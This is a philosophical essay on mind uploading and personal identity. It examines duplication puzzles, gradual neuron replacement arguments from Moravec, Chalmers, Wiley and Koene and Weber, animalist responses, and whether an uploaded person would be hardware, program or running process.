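A defender of copying can say that the difference lies in the causal history. A machine that matched Wittgenstein by coincidence would be a replica, but anything made from the scan would be Wittgenstein, so the British are mistaken about what they can make. This view is consistent, but it gives odd results when combined with the non-branching clause. If both societies start their computers at the same moment, neither machine is Wittgenstein, and the British get their replica only because the Austrians started a machine too.

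### The closest continuer

Defenders of uploading are likely to say that if Ruth's brain is unharmed, she survives as the patient and the copies are new people. Olson agrees that this sounds right, but objects that it adds a second arbitrary rule to the first, because the body would determine which one is Ruth when there are rivals but be unnecessary when there are none.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory applies one rule to both situations. As Brown (2024) states it in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, a later entity is Ruth if it is the one most closely linked to her and the link is close enough. The patient has Ruth's body as well as her psychology, so she is a closer continuer than either copy. If the scan had destroyed Ruth's brain and the technicians had started only one copy, that copy would have been her closest continuer. On this theory, Chalmers's second premise is false, and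 Brown concludes that we could survive destructive copying.

The drawback is that who someone is can depend on events that have nothing to do with them. Suppose that technicians scan Ruth, discard what they believe is her dead brain, and start a copy in another city. Ruth is now in that city if the brain is dead, but if a nurse has secretly kept it alive, she is still in the hospital and the person in the machine came into existence today. We may accept something like this for clubs. Whether the five people who still meet on Thursdays are the old chess club could depend on whether thirty other members are meeting across town. It is much harder to believe that a nurse's actions in another city could determine whether the person in the machine is sixty years old or one day old.

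The order of events creates further problems. On Wednesday, after the patient dies, A and B are equally close to Ruth, so neither is the closest. If the technicians had started only A, the theory should imply that Ruth dies on Wednesday rather than moving into A. A was already running on Tuesday, when the patient was Ruth, so if A were Ruth too, one person would have been in two places. But if Ruth had died in the scanner on Monday, the theory would imply that she survived as A.

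Chalmers mentions another possible sequence, in which technicians make a series of uploads from a preserved brain and eventually reactivate the brain itself. Suppose the first upload has been running for thirty years when the brain wakes up. If the upload has been Ruth all this time, the woman who wakes up in Ruth's own brain is not Ruth. If the woman is Ruth, the upload was wrong for thirty years to think it was Ruth, because of a reactivation that hadn't happened yet.

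### Letting identity branch

Michael Cerullo, who defends uploading, thinks a person can have more than one successor. On his theory of branching identity, a person's consciousness continues in any later being that has at least half of her psychological structure. He cites split-brain patients as evidence. Someone who loses either hemisphere can remain conscious, so if surgeons only disconnect the two, he argues, the original consciousness should continue in both. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because philosophers still disagree about whether the patients' consciousness divides.

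In the Monday case, Cerullo's theory suggests that Ruth's consciousness continues in the patient, A, and B. One advantage of the theory is that what happens to B never affects whether she continues in A. But Cerullo leaves open some questions about timing, including whether two uploads started a minute apart would share an identity.

Cerullo concedes that it is hard to imagine one person becoming several, but he points out that we can't picture a fourth dimension either. There is also a logical problem: if A and B are each numerically identical to Ruth, then A is B. Cerullo finds the term "numerical identity" unhelpful and prefers to speak of the continuity of consciousness. His theory is easier to defend if it concerns a relation that one person can have to several others, as in Chalmers's fission reply. But then it doesn't answer the persistence question, because a person could know that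 her consciousness would continue in a machine and still ask whether she would be the machine.

Cerullo also recommends destructive over harmless copying, because a harmless scan leaves behind a branch that will die. By Wednesday the patient has had experiences that neither copy shares, so her death is the end of someone, even if A and B live on. A destructive scan would have ended her biological life on Monday, before she had those experiences.

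### People made of stages

Two further replies divide a life into *temporal parts*, or stages. A stage of Ruth's life, such as her childhood, includes all of her for as long as it lasts, unlike a body part such as her nose.

David Lewis held that a person is a whole made up of stages that are all psychologically connected with one another, and that is not part of any larger such whole. A and B are not connected in this way on Tuesday, because neither one's mental states depend on the other's, so no person includes stages of both. But Ruth's stages before the scan are connected with the later stages of the patient, of A and of B, so they belong to three people, who shared all their stages until Monday. Olson compares such people to railway lines that share a track for part of their length and then diverge. In 1972 Perry had already used a similar solution to defend theories like Grice's and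 Quinton's against the duplication argument.

On this view, nobody is identical to two people, and Williams's argument fails because it assumes that there was only one person to begin with. The drawback is that the view implies that three people walked into the clinic on Monday, thinking the same thoughts in the same place, and that even they couldn't have told there were three of them. It also implies that there would have been only one person if the technicians had cancelled Tuesday's work.

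A defender can reply that whether one road or two run through a village may also depend on whether there is a fork further on. But a road, unlike a person, has no thoughts about its future. On the defender's view, when Ruth thinks on Monday morning, "I hope I live until Thursday", three people are thinking it, and only two of them will live that long.

Stage theory, which Theodore Sider defends, identifies a person with a single brief stage, so only one person walks into the clinic. To say that Ruth *will be* A means that A has a later stage connected in the right way with her present one, not that the two stages are identical. She will therefore be the patient, she will be A, and she will be B, without contradiction. But it is also true on Monday that she will be dead on Thursday and that she will be alive on Thursday. The theory can treat Ruth's survival as A like her survival until tomorrow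 only by denying that either is strictly a case of one thing existing at two times.

The table applies each reply to the three days.

| Reply | Monday, after the scan | Tuesday, after the copies start | Wednesday, after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-branching clause, if branching takes effect when the copies start | The patient is Ruth | Nobody is Ruth; the patient, A and B are three new people | Nobody is Ruth; A and B live on |
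| Closest-continuer theory | The patient is Ruth | The patient is Ruth; A and B are new people | Ruth is dead |
| Branching identity | Ruth continues in the patient | Ruth continues in the patient, A and B | Ruth continues in A and B |
| Lewis's view | One of the three people who shared Ruth's body is at home; the other two have no stages at this time | All three exist and no longer share stages | One is dead and two live on |
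| Stage theory | The patient used to be Ruth | The patient, A and B each used to be Ruth | A and B each used to be Ruth |

### How far stages rescue copying

Olson thinks that temporal parts solve both the branching problem and the duplication problem. If the Austrians load a scan of Wittgenstein into their computer, the present stages there belong to two conscious beings. One was born in 1889 and wrote the *Tractatus*, while the other began to exist today. If the first being counts as a person, the Austrians have brought Wittgenstein back, and if the second does, they have made a replica. According to Olson, which of them counts depends only on how we use the word "person", so societies that use it differently would disagree only about the word.

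This leaves open whether we should use the word for beings that pass from a brain to a computer. Olson uses the kidnappers example to suggest that we shouldn't, because a person seems to have no selfish reason to care about her copy. He also imagines criminals who can scan sleeping people from a distance and torture the copies. He would worry much less that they might scan him tonight than that they might torture the man who would wake up in his bed. If copying preserved what he cares about in his own future, he should worry equally about both.

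In both examples the original survives the scan, so someone could say that destructive copying gives Ruth a selfish reason to care about the copy, even though harmless copying doesn't. Olson replies that he knows of no philosopher who has held this, and that Parfit assumes in his arguments that what matters can't depend on whether some third person exists. This reply relies on the idea behind Chalmers's second premise, applied to what Ruth should care about instead of to who she is. Anyone who accepts the closest-continuer theory has already rejected that idea about identity, and may see no reason to accept it about what matters.

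Olson doesn't think duplication is the deepest problem for uploading, partly because a branching case is much harder to construct when engineers replace a brain bit by bit. In the usual version, they destroy each part as they copy it, so the machine and a complete original never exist at the same time.

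## Replacing a brain part by part

Gradual replacement seems to frighten people less than a scan does, perhaps because it leaves no one else who could claim to be the original person. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) describe a popular view that a person would survive gradual replacement, but that a destructive scan would kill her and produce someone else. They think this view is mistaken because both procedures can produce exactly the same machine. If the popular view is right, replacing the parts slowly must achieve something that replacing them all at once does not.

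### Moravec's operation

Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, describes an operation during which the patient stays awake. Suppose the patient is Ruth. A robot surgeon numbs her skull and opens it, with an idle computer standing next to the table. The surgeon then works as follows:

1. It scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface, recording their structure and chemistry without damaging them.
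2. It writes a program that models the clump and runs it on a small part of the computer.
3. It connects the edges of the clump to the computer, so that the program receives the same inputs as the neurons, and checks with Ruth that the model is accurate.
4. It inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of her brain. These change nothing until Ruth presses a button, which connects the program in place of the clump.
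5. Ruth presses and releases the button until she is satisfied that it makes no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent and removes the clump.

The surgeon repeats this for the next clump, and occasionally merges several programs into one that is more efficient. When no brain is left, the surgeon disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new body. Moravec says the patient would not even have lost her train of thought.

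The patient's train of thought would have to continue for months or years. Wiley and Koene's figures imply that a brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 860 million of Moravec's 100-neuron clumps, so testing each clump for one second would take 27 years. Without the tests, the surgeon could finish in 100 days by replacing 10,000 neurons every second, day and night.

Moravec also suggests a gentler method. The surgeon cuts the corpus callosum and connects the cut ends to a computer, which passes messages between the hemispheres and learns from them. As the brain fails with age, the computer takes over the functions the brain loses. Although this replacement is also gradual, it does not guarantee a functional isomorph, because the computer learns to imitate the hemispheres from the messages they exchange and might never reproduce what goes on inside them.

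Chalmers stipulates that the result is one. In his version, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job, and after 100 months nothing biological is left. He calls the system after *n* months Dave*ₙ*.

### Whether Dave would stay conscious

Chalmers first uses gradual replacement to argue that the final system would be conscious. If it were not, the person's consciousness would have to disappear during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually.

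If consciousness disappeared suddenly when engineers replaced one component, they could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces. The loss would then either fade in over several pieces or happen at one of them, which the engineers could divide again. If the loss stayed sudden however finely they divided the component, one neuron or less would make the difference between a rich mental life and none. Chalmers says in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that this would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of.

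To show what is wrong with the idea that consciousness would fade as the brain is replaced, Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, whose brain is half replaced, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He may complain about the noise, though he hears only a distant rumble. He can't notice any of this because his parts interact just as they did when he was fully biological, so he says and judges the same things as before. Joe is rational and conscious but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers admits that this is not contradictory, but he thinks we have good reason to believe that conscious beings are not like this. He concludes that consciousness most likely stays throughout the replacement.

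Ruth's button can't show whether her experience changes, because if the program sends the rest of her brain the same signals as the neurons did, she will report no difference either way. Chalmers also uses this kind of switch in his "dancing qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). If silicon produced different experiences, someone could switch Ruth's experiences back and forth without her noticing, which he finds even harder to believe than fading. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, replies that this isn't absurd at all, because we should not be surprised that introspection misses a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals.

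The biological objection is that neurons do something for consciousness that silicon can't. John Searle imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a program, without understanding a word, and argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. *Human Mind and Its Carriers* (Vasilyev, 2021) explains that if the brain's biological material is responsible for consciousness, consciousness would fade because each replacement removes some of what produces it. Someone who believes this already thinks the finished robot's claims to be conscious are false, so they have little reason to trust Joe's claims, which silicon partly produces. Chalmers can answer that there is nobody in the unconscious robot to be mistaken, whereas Joe is a conscious man with a working mind. Joe is therefore a stranger case than the robot, but a biological theorist may expect people with half-silicon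 brains to be strange.

Vasilyev argues against Searle that a man who could answer every question in Chinese, including what is on the table in front of him, would have to learn what some of the symbols mean. But he also finds a hidden premise in Chalmers's argument, that consciousness contributes nothing to what people do beyond the physical workings of the brain. Suppose it does contribute something. If engineers build that contribution into the chips, the chips will produce the behaviour whether or not the patient is conscious, and we lose our reason to think consciousness is still there. If they leave it out, a patient who loses consciousness will behave differently, so there will be no one like Joe. Vasilyev therefore thinks Chalmers's argument needs one of three doubtful theories: that consciousness is identical with physical processes, that it has no effects, or that something mental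 underlies everything physical. He concludes that nobody can predict what gradual replacement would do to a person.

Chalmers's conclusion is also conditional. He gives us some reason to believe that Dave would stay conscious *if* silicon could do everything his neurons do. But as Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Chalmers's principle is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires, in which case engineers could never make the chips.

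### From one month to the next

Granting that Dave₁₀₀ is conscious, Chalmers argues that he is Dave:

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*.
2. If that is true for every *n* below 100, then Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

The first premise is plausible because changing 1% of a brain does not seem enough to replace one person with another. If a critic insists that it is, Chalmers asks about smaller and smaller portions, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron can end a person's life. Neurons die in everyone's brain, so we would have to wonder whether this had already happened to us. The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity, applied a hundred times.

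He adds a second argument, for a patient who is conscious the whole time. Replacing a few neurons does not interrupt consciousness, so it continues from each moment to the next. Consciousness is then continuous throughout the procedure, so there is a single stream of it, and that is enough for the original person to survive.

Chalmers then speeds up the procedure. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes hours, and if hours, then minutes. Suppose a conscious moment lasts a tenth of a second. A procedure lasting an hour replaces one part in 36,000 of the brain during each moment, one lasting a minute replaces one part in 600, and one lasting a second replaces a tenth. Chalmers concedes that at some speed the case for continuous consciousness becomes less secure, but he finds no difference in principle between minutes and seconds,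 or between seconds and an instant. So if Dave survives gradual replacement, he also seems to survive when the engineers destroy his whole brain and replace it at once. This contradicts the conclusion of the argument from non-destructive copying, so at least one of the arguments must be unsound.

### Heaps, degrees and ships

Chalmers acknowledges that his first argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, or sorites paradox. This is a reason to be suspicious of it. Taking one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so by repeating the step we can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. The same reasoning would show that Ruth survives every operation in Parfit's combined spectrum, including the one that leaves a replica of Greta Garbo.

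This shows that a series of harmless-looking steps is not enough to establish who Dave₁₀₀ is, but it doesn't show that he is someone else. We know the heap argument goes wrong because we can see that one grain isn't a heap. Wiley and Koene, defending their own argument against the same charge, point out that nobody can similarly see that the person at the end of an upload is different from the person at the beginning, since that is the point in dispute.

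The argument from a single stream of consciousness does not rely on small differences in the same way, but it has its own problem. Imagine that surgeons make the changes of the combined spectrum one after another on a patient who stays awake. Her stream of consciousness might never break, though by the end she has Garbo's body and character. If she has not survived, a single stream is not enough for a single person. In a later paper, *The Singularity*, Chalmers allows that continuity of consciousness might be our best guide to identity without being infallible, because we can perhaps conceive of a stream that has one subject at the start and another at the end.

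A critic might say instead that survival comes in degrees. Dave would survive to a large degree from one month to the next but to a smaller degree over longer periods, so the procedure would slowly kill him. Reid would have rejected this, since he thought nobody could be partly the same person. Chalmers objects that the matter in our brains also changes over the years, so if gradual replacement kills Dave, ordinary life may be slowly killing us too. The critic must then explain why silicon is worse than new organic molecules. An animalist may be able to explain this, but someone who only counts how much of the original brain is left cannot.

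Chalmers thinks the best reply for those who reject instant replacement is that the intermediate systems are essential to preserving identity. In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, sailors replace the planks of a wooden ship one at a time until none of the original planks remain. It is natural to say that this is still the same ship, even if they finish in days or minutes. But if they burned the ship and built a duplicate from new planks, they would arguably have a new ship, because the planks would not be joining an existing one as they do in gradual replacement.

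This explains how Dave could survive a procedure lasting a minute but not an instant one. Chalmers doubts that we can rely on the comparison with a ship, because whether the ship is the same seems to be partly a question about how to use the word "ship", while survival seems to be a deeper matter. That might be a reason to distrust the comparison, but it doesn't refute the reply. Someone who denies that Dave would survive instant replacement needs only a relevant difference between changing a thing and making another one, and Chalmers has not shown that people are an exception.

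### Whether slow is safer than sudden

Wiley and Koene argue in two stages that there is no such difference. They first imagine that technicians use data from a destructive scan to build an artificial brain identical, atom for atom, to the one that gradual replacement would have produced. They then compare both procedures with instant replacement, in which billions of artificial neurons sit beside the real ones until a master switch swaps them all at once.

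The first stage concerns distance. Scanning seems to move a mind across a room, but even an artificial neuron in the skull must be some 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. If a jump of a few microns preserves a person and a jump of a metre doesn't, there must be either a sharp limit in between or a range in which the result is partly the old person and partly a new one. Wiley and Koene find both possibilities absurd and conclude that distance is irrelevant. They add that the tiny jumps in a whole brain total hundreds or thousands of kilometres. That sum proves little, since it combines the jumps of different neurons, each of which is still tiny.

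In the second stage, Wiley and Koene make the same argument about speed. A limit on how fast engineers may replace neurons would be as arbitrary as a limit on distance, and no examination of the finished brain could reveal whether the engineers had exceeded it. So gradual replacement, instant replacement and destructive copying should all preserve the person, or none of them should. Wiley and Koene favour the view that all three do, but someone convinced that a destructive scan is fatal could equally use their reasoning to conclude that gradual replacement is fatal too.

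The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both procedures, though for a different reason. They argue that a person who went from a brain to a computer would have to jump there, and that objects don't move in this way. Chalmers answers that some do, since a university can move to another town by decree without passing through the space in between. It may matter that a university, unlike a brain, is not a single material thing, but his reply about gradual replacement does not depend on this example. Corabi and Schneider object to a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new system is born. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment, because the system goes from 99% biological to 98% and so on, and if the person moves, she moves one neuron at a time.

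They also argue that if gradual replacement preserved consciousness, engineers could gradually move one person to two places. Chalmers replies that the new parts have to work with what is left of the brain. A backup that has no effect on the brain isn't part of the system, and two sets of circuits that both control it are more naturally counted as one system than two. If engineers did produce two independent systems, this would be another case of fission.

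Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the popular view that Wiley and Koene attack. Selective optimists think we could survive some kinds of uploading but not others. Weber points out that the speed of replacement already matters to us for ordinary things. A car with a new clutch is the same car, but if the mechanics throw away every part and assemble the same model from new ones, the customer gets a different car, even though the two are exactly alike.

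Weber bases the difference on *immanent causation*, in which earlier states of a thing cause its later states from within. Weber's example is an object with 100 equal parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become integrated and count as an old part. If *r* parts are replaced in each unit of time, then once the process is under way there are 3*r* new parts at any moment, and old parts produce 100 − 3*r* per cent of the object's next state. The figure is 97% when *r* is 1, 85% when it is 5, and 70% when it is 10. If *r* is 34, the last original part is replaced before any new part has become an old one, and the figure falls to zero. It is also zero for instant replacement and destructive copying, because only new parts produce the first state of the new brain.

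This explains what slowness might achieve better than an arbitrary speed limit does, but it may allow a much faster replacement than people expect. According to Weber, an artificial neuron becomes an old part by taking an active role in the brain's work. Neurons exchange signals in a fraction of a second. If that is all it takes, a procedure lasting a few minutes might be as good as one lasting ten years.

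Weber's account also fits some procedures better than others. If the artificial neurons are in Ruth's skull, we can easily think of one brain that slowly turns to silicon. In Moravec's operation, the replacements are programs on a computer that stood by the table from the start, and the surgeon sometimes merges these programs. It is less clear that a single piece of hardware begins as a brain and ends as that computer.

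The argument also requires the premise that nobody can survive unless their "mental hardware" continues to exist. Defenders of the wide reading of the psychological criterion will reject this, since they think that any reliable cause of psychological continuity is enough. Even if the premise is true, it states only a necessary condition for survival, so the argument gives a reason to think that copying fails but does not prove that gradual replacement succeeds. Weber claims only that it is reasonable to treat the two differently. In response to Wiley and Koene's dilemma about where to draw the line, Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases of survival for people, as there are for cars and trees. Weber suggests that we find this hard to believe about ourselves because we imagine our future from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline experience.

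Barry Dainton reaches a similar position by focusing on consciousness instead of hardware. According to Chalmers, Dainton holds that gradual replacement preserves identity because the stream of consciousness, or at least the potential for it, continues. Destructive copying, on this view, breaks the stream.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual replacement is a form of survival, and certain that it is the safest form of uploading. One can agree that it is safest without refuting Wiley and Koene, because Ruth loses nothing by choosing the slow procedure if they are right, and the choice saves her life if Weber or Dainton is right. This argument assumes that both procedures work equally well, which engineers would have to establish.

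### What animalists should say

Replacing Ruth's brain leaves most of her body intact. If the artificial neurons keep her breathing and her heart keeps beating, then on Olson and van Inwagen's view, the living animal on the operating table is still Ruth. Weber notes that the standard biological view may therefore also lead to selective optimism, because a destructive scan, unlike gradual replacement, presumably destroys the whole organism.

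Ruth might not want this form of survival. If Olson is right that an animal can't have inorganic parts, the circuits in her skull are no more part of her than a swallowed coin would be. By the end, the animal is alive but has no brain. The circuits do the thinking, and the words "I'm still here" come from her mouth but express the thoughts of something else. Halfway through, it is hard to say who is thinking, because neither the remaining neurons nor the circuits could produce the thoughts alone. Animalists therefore face another version of the problem of the extra thinker, which they had hoped only their opponents would face.

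They can avoid it by allowing that an artificial neuron becomes part of the animal, which then thinks with it. Not every part of an animal is alive. Tooth enamel contains no living cells, but a tiger's teeth seem to be as much a part of it as its tongue. Engineers make the circuits, whereas a tiger grows its own teeth, but a transplanted kidney also comes from outside and seems to become part of the patient when it starts to do a kidney's work. An artificial neuron that controls breathing helps to keep the animal alive, so we can reasonably count it as part of the animal too.

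Suppose the engineers go on to replace Ruth's heart, liver, muscles and skin. At some point there will no longer be an organism, though we may not be able to tell when from the percentage of living tissue. An organism takes in food and uses it to maintain and rebuild itself. A pump or a silicon circuit does not do this, so a technician has to repair it when it wears out. As long as the remaining tissue still feeds and repairs itself as a unit, even with a lot of mechanical help, it makes sense to say that a human animal is there. A robot with a patch of living skin would contain living cells, but it would not be a human animal. There is probably no exact moment at which one becomes the other. This need not be a problem for animalists, since ordinary deaths often have no exact moment either.

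Ayers and Mackie's view, on which a well-preserved corpse is still the animal, gives little support to the claim that the animal survives this replacement. A functional isomorph of Ruth's brain copies how her neurons affect one another, but living neurons also have to absorb nutrients and maintain themselves, and the circuits needn't reproduce any of the organisation that lets them do so.

Engineers might instead use artificial cells that take in nutrients, repair themselves and make their own replacements. An animalist who defines organisms by what they do could then accept that Ruth had survived the loss of every natural cell, much as she survived the loss of the molecules she was born with. An animalist who thinks a human animal must be made of a particular kind of biological material could not accept this. Animalists can also answer Chalmers's comparison with ordinary changes of matter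 by pointing out that when Ruth eats, her own metabolism turns food into new tissue, whereas a silicon circuit only takes over one of the jobs the old tissue did.

The new animalists think that an organism goes where its brain goes. Weber suggests that they can accept gradual replacement because the partly artificial brain supports the relevant human capacities throughout. But they would then have to say that a silicon brain with no living cells is a human organism, which is harder to believe than the same claim about a living brain in a vat.

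Other animalists should advise Ruth to stop before the last step of Moravec's operation. When the surgeon disconnects her old body and installs the computer in a new one, the animal stays behind on the table.

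## What in the machine the person would be

Suppose that Ruth survives a transfer to a computer in the clinic. She might now be the hardware, the metal and silicon object on the bench. She might be the program, which the technicians could also keep on a disk or run somewhere else. Or she might be the running process, a particular run of the program that begins when someone starts it. Switching off, copying or replacing the computer would affect these three things differently.

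### Why Ruth could not be the computer

The hardware seems the natural choice. If a human is a material thing that thinks, a machine person should be one too. But Olson argues that a defender of uploading can't say this:

1. If uploading moves Ruth, the person in the computer afterwards used to be a human being.
2. The computer was never a human being. It was in a warehouse while Ruth was at home.
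3. So Ruth is not the computer.
4. If a computer could ever be a person, programming it in the right way would make it one, and uploading programs it in that way.
5. In that case there would be two people after the upload: Ruth, and the computer, which has just become a person.

Both would seem to remember Ruth's wedding, and neither could know whether she had really been there. Olson finds this absurd and concludes that if people can move into computers, no computer can itself be a person or even conscious. At best, a conscious being might "inhabit" one.

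This is the problem of the extra thinker again, with a computer in place of the animal. Noonan could give the same reply, that the computer shares Ruth's thoughts but the word "I" refers only to Ruth. Someone who finds that hard to believe could argue instead that if a computer can be conscious, the person on the bench after the upload is the computer, and Ruth has not moved.

The argument assumes that the computer existed before the transfer, but when engineers replace Ruth's neurons inside her own skull, no complete computer exists beforehand. If the silicon brain at the end is the same object as the living brain at the start, someone who thinks that Ruth is her brain can say that she has become a piece of hardware. That reply doesn't work for Moravec's operation, because the computer is beside the table from the beginning.

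Hardware is also a poor candidate if programs can move between processors. Moravec describes a machine whose operating system shifts parts of a program from one processor to another in the middle of a computation. A mind on such a machine might run on an entirely different set of processors from moment to moment, without any interruption in its thinking. If Ruth were a particular set of processors, her thinking would often continue on hardware that was not her.

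### The person as a pattern

Moravec thinks a person can make such moves. He rejects "body identity", which defines a person by the stuff of a human body, in favor of "pattern identity", which defines a person by "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body".

Olson quotes two other writers who say similar things. The inventor Ray Kurzweil observes that living things constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, and compares what remains to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks. Perhaps, he says, "I am a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time." The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests that a person is the "organization of information that has structured your body's control system".

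Kurzweil's observation doesn't establish much. Locke's oak also exchanges its matter, and we can say the oak persists without calling it a pattern. An animalist can say the same about Ruth.

The view can explain uploading only if it is the claim that Ruth literally *is* a pattern. Olson distinguishes this from the milder claim that being a person means having a certain pattern, which an animalist could accept. A pattern in this sense is what philosophers call a universal, something many objects can have at once, as many flowers can have the same colour.

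Moravec illustrates this with the message "I am not jelly". It passes from his brain through his keyboard and a lot of wire into thousands of printed books, but he thinks it is most useful to call it a single message. It lasts until the last copy is gone and nobody remembers it well enough to reconstruct it.

If people are like messages, double copying seems harmless. Let *p* be the pattern that is Ruth, and let *a* and *b* be two different computers that have it, so *a* ≠ *b*. Ruth is identical to *p*, not to *a* or *b*, and an object can have a pattern without being identical to it, so Williams's contradiction doesn't arise. The view also implies that the British Wittgenstein Society can't have the mere replica it wanted, because both societies would get Wittgenstein himself, each computer being an instance of the man born in 1889.

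However, the solution may last only an instant. One computer faces a window and the other faces a wall, so they soon have different experiences. Moravec accepts that two active copies will become different people. He thinks that destroying one of them immediately would kill nobody, but that destroying it after a year would be the murder of a unique human being. But if a year of new experiences makes the copies different patterns, it should also make Ruth a different pattern from the one she was last year. Moravec half accepts this, since he calls the person on an old backup tape "a slightly different person". But then his pattern identity is a kind of likeness that comes in degrees, unlike numerical identity.

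### Whether a pattern could think

Olson says the pattern view is "impossible to take seriously". Ruth's body has many patterns, including the present arrangement of her limbs and the flow of material through her gut. If she is a pattern and she thinks, exactly one of these patterns must be doing the thinking, and Olson has no idea what could single it out. If thinking instead consists in *having* a certain pattern, then the thinker is the organism that has it, and nobody can upload an organism.

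His other reason is that universals never change. If someone moves the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the chairs go from having one pattern to having another, but neither pattern changes. Ruth does change when she falls asleep, wakes up or thinks, so she can't be a universal. She could be a particular instance of a pattern, but so is every other object, and that doesn't explain how she could get into a computer.

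Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, suggests replies to both objections but doesn't claim they are decisive. Finding the right pattern is no harder than finding the exact boundaries of a material thing. We can't say exactly which atoms make up a particular cat, and we can also ask whether *Moby-Dick* is the novel with or without a certain comma. Patterns may also be able to change. When an author revises a novel, the novel itself seems to change, not just a printed copy. Finally, a believer in souls can truly say "I run fast" even though only her body runs. Perhaps a pattern can likewise think through the machine that has it.

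The reply about commas is a fair answer to part of the first objection, but it doesn't explain why any pattern should be a thinker. The comparison with running is less successful, because a believer in souls says that the body runs but the soul itself thinks. If Ruth thinks only because a computer does her thinking, then the computer thinks, and Olson's problem of two thinkers returns.

If a revised novel can lose a chapter and still be the same novel, its identity can't depend on its exact sequence of words. Presumably it depends on the history of the text, in which one version came from another. But two editors might revise the same manuscript in incompatible ways, and we would have to ask which result was the original novel. So a pattern that can't change avoids the problem of double copies, but it can't think. If we let the pattern change, it may be able to think, but the problem returns.

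Jaeger (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *The myth of mind uploading*. He accuses believers in uploading of what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, which is to mistake an abstraction for the concrete thing it was abstracted from. A living brain contains a continuous tangle of electrical, chemical and mechanical events. Scientists pick out rule-based patterns in this tangle, and believers in uploading then treat the patterns as the mind itself.

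This counts against the claim that Ruth is a program, because a program is an abstraction. It doesn't apply in the same way to the claim that she is a running process, because electrical activity in a computer is as concrete as electrical activity in a brain, even if the engineers needed an abstract description to produce it. Jaeger also doubts that such activity could be a mind at all, but that is an objection to machine consciousness in general.

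### Plays, faxes and paintings

Walker tries to keep what is attractive in the pattern view without making a person *only* a pattern. He relies on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If "the" appears twenty times on a page, we can count twenty words (tokens) or one word (a type).

Walker thinks that arguments against branching confuse types with tokens. Shakespeare's handwritten *Hamlet* disappeared long ago, and no printed copy is the same token as that manuscript, but anyone can still read the same play. Likewise, if technicians destroyed Walker in a scanner and started a thousand robots from the scan, the original token would be gone but the type would exist in all thousand robots. He concludes that bodily theories are right about tokens and psychological theories are right about types. If the scan left him unharmed, he would have a better claim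 than any robot to be Mark Walker, because he would be both the same type and the same token as before.

Walker also tries to show that the type can be worth more than the token. In his thought experiment, aliens tell you that tonight you will have a stroke that will destroy many of your memories and dull your mind. They can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may survive. Most people he asked preferred that the replica survive. He compares this with choosing a complete copy of a lost Shakespeare play over a manuscript in Shakespeare's handwriting that lacks the last two pages.

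Patrick Hopkins objects that identity means being literally one thing, not being exactly similar. Walker replies by asking whether he and Hopkins read the same *Hamlet* or two exactly similar plays. It does sound odd to say they read two plays. But Ruth never much doubted that her type could survive. When she asks whether *she* will wake up after the scan, she seems to be asking about the woman on the table, who can be hungry or in pain while other tokens of her type are not, and Walker answers that this woman will not wake up.

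Goldwater reaches a related conclusion, that uploading the contents of Ruth's brain would upload Ruth only if she *is* those contents. He compares uploading to faxing. A fax machine sends instructions for marking a new sheet of paper at the other end, and the original sheet stays where it was. Uploading a file works the same way.

Goldwater then compares two artists who want their work to survive. A novelist can be satisfied if someone scans her novel and burns the manuscript, since any accurate copy is as good as any other. A painter whose canvas is scanned and burned has lost her painting, however good the scan. According to Goldwater, the cases differ because a novel is an abstract object and a painting is a particular thing. He argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is also an abstract object.

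This makes uploading incompatible with most of the standard theories, even Locke's. In Locke's example, the prince's soul carries his consciousness into the cobbler's body as an envelope carries a letter, whereas uploading is like faxing the letter. Goldwater also denies that gradual replacement is a kind of uploading, since replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre doesn't fax it anywhere. He rejects Chalmers's step from surviving gradual replacement to surviving an instant upload because the two procedures have little in common except the name.

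Psychological theorists can say that Ruth is in the computer, without accepting that she herself had to travel down the wire, because its states depend in the right way on hers and she has no other continuer. Goldwater would answer that this describes how to make a good facsimile. His analogy shows that anyone who holds that Ruth is a particular thing can't explain her survival just by the survival of her information, though it doesn't settle whether persons are more like novels or paintings.

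### Pausing, restoring and multiplying

The three candidates have different implications for things that people routinely do with computers.

| If Ruth is | The machine is off for a century | The machine burns and a backup replaces it | A thousand machines run the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware | She exists but isn't conscious | She is dead | There are a thousand people, at most one of them Ruth |
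| The program | She exists but isn't conscious | She exists throughout, if the backup is up to date | There is one person, in a thousand places |
| The running process | She is interrupted, or has ended | The old process has ended and another has begun | There are a thousand people |

The hardware view most easily explains how Ruth could still exist while paused, since a computer that is off is still a computer. The program also exists during a pause, but the program view may make existence too easy, since if technicians printed the program in a book, Ruth would exist in the book. Moravec goes further and wonders whether a person's future experiences are already implicit in the message that describes her, so that she would need no hardware, but he declines to pursue the idea.

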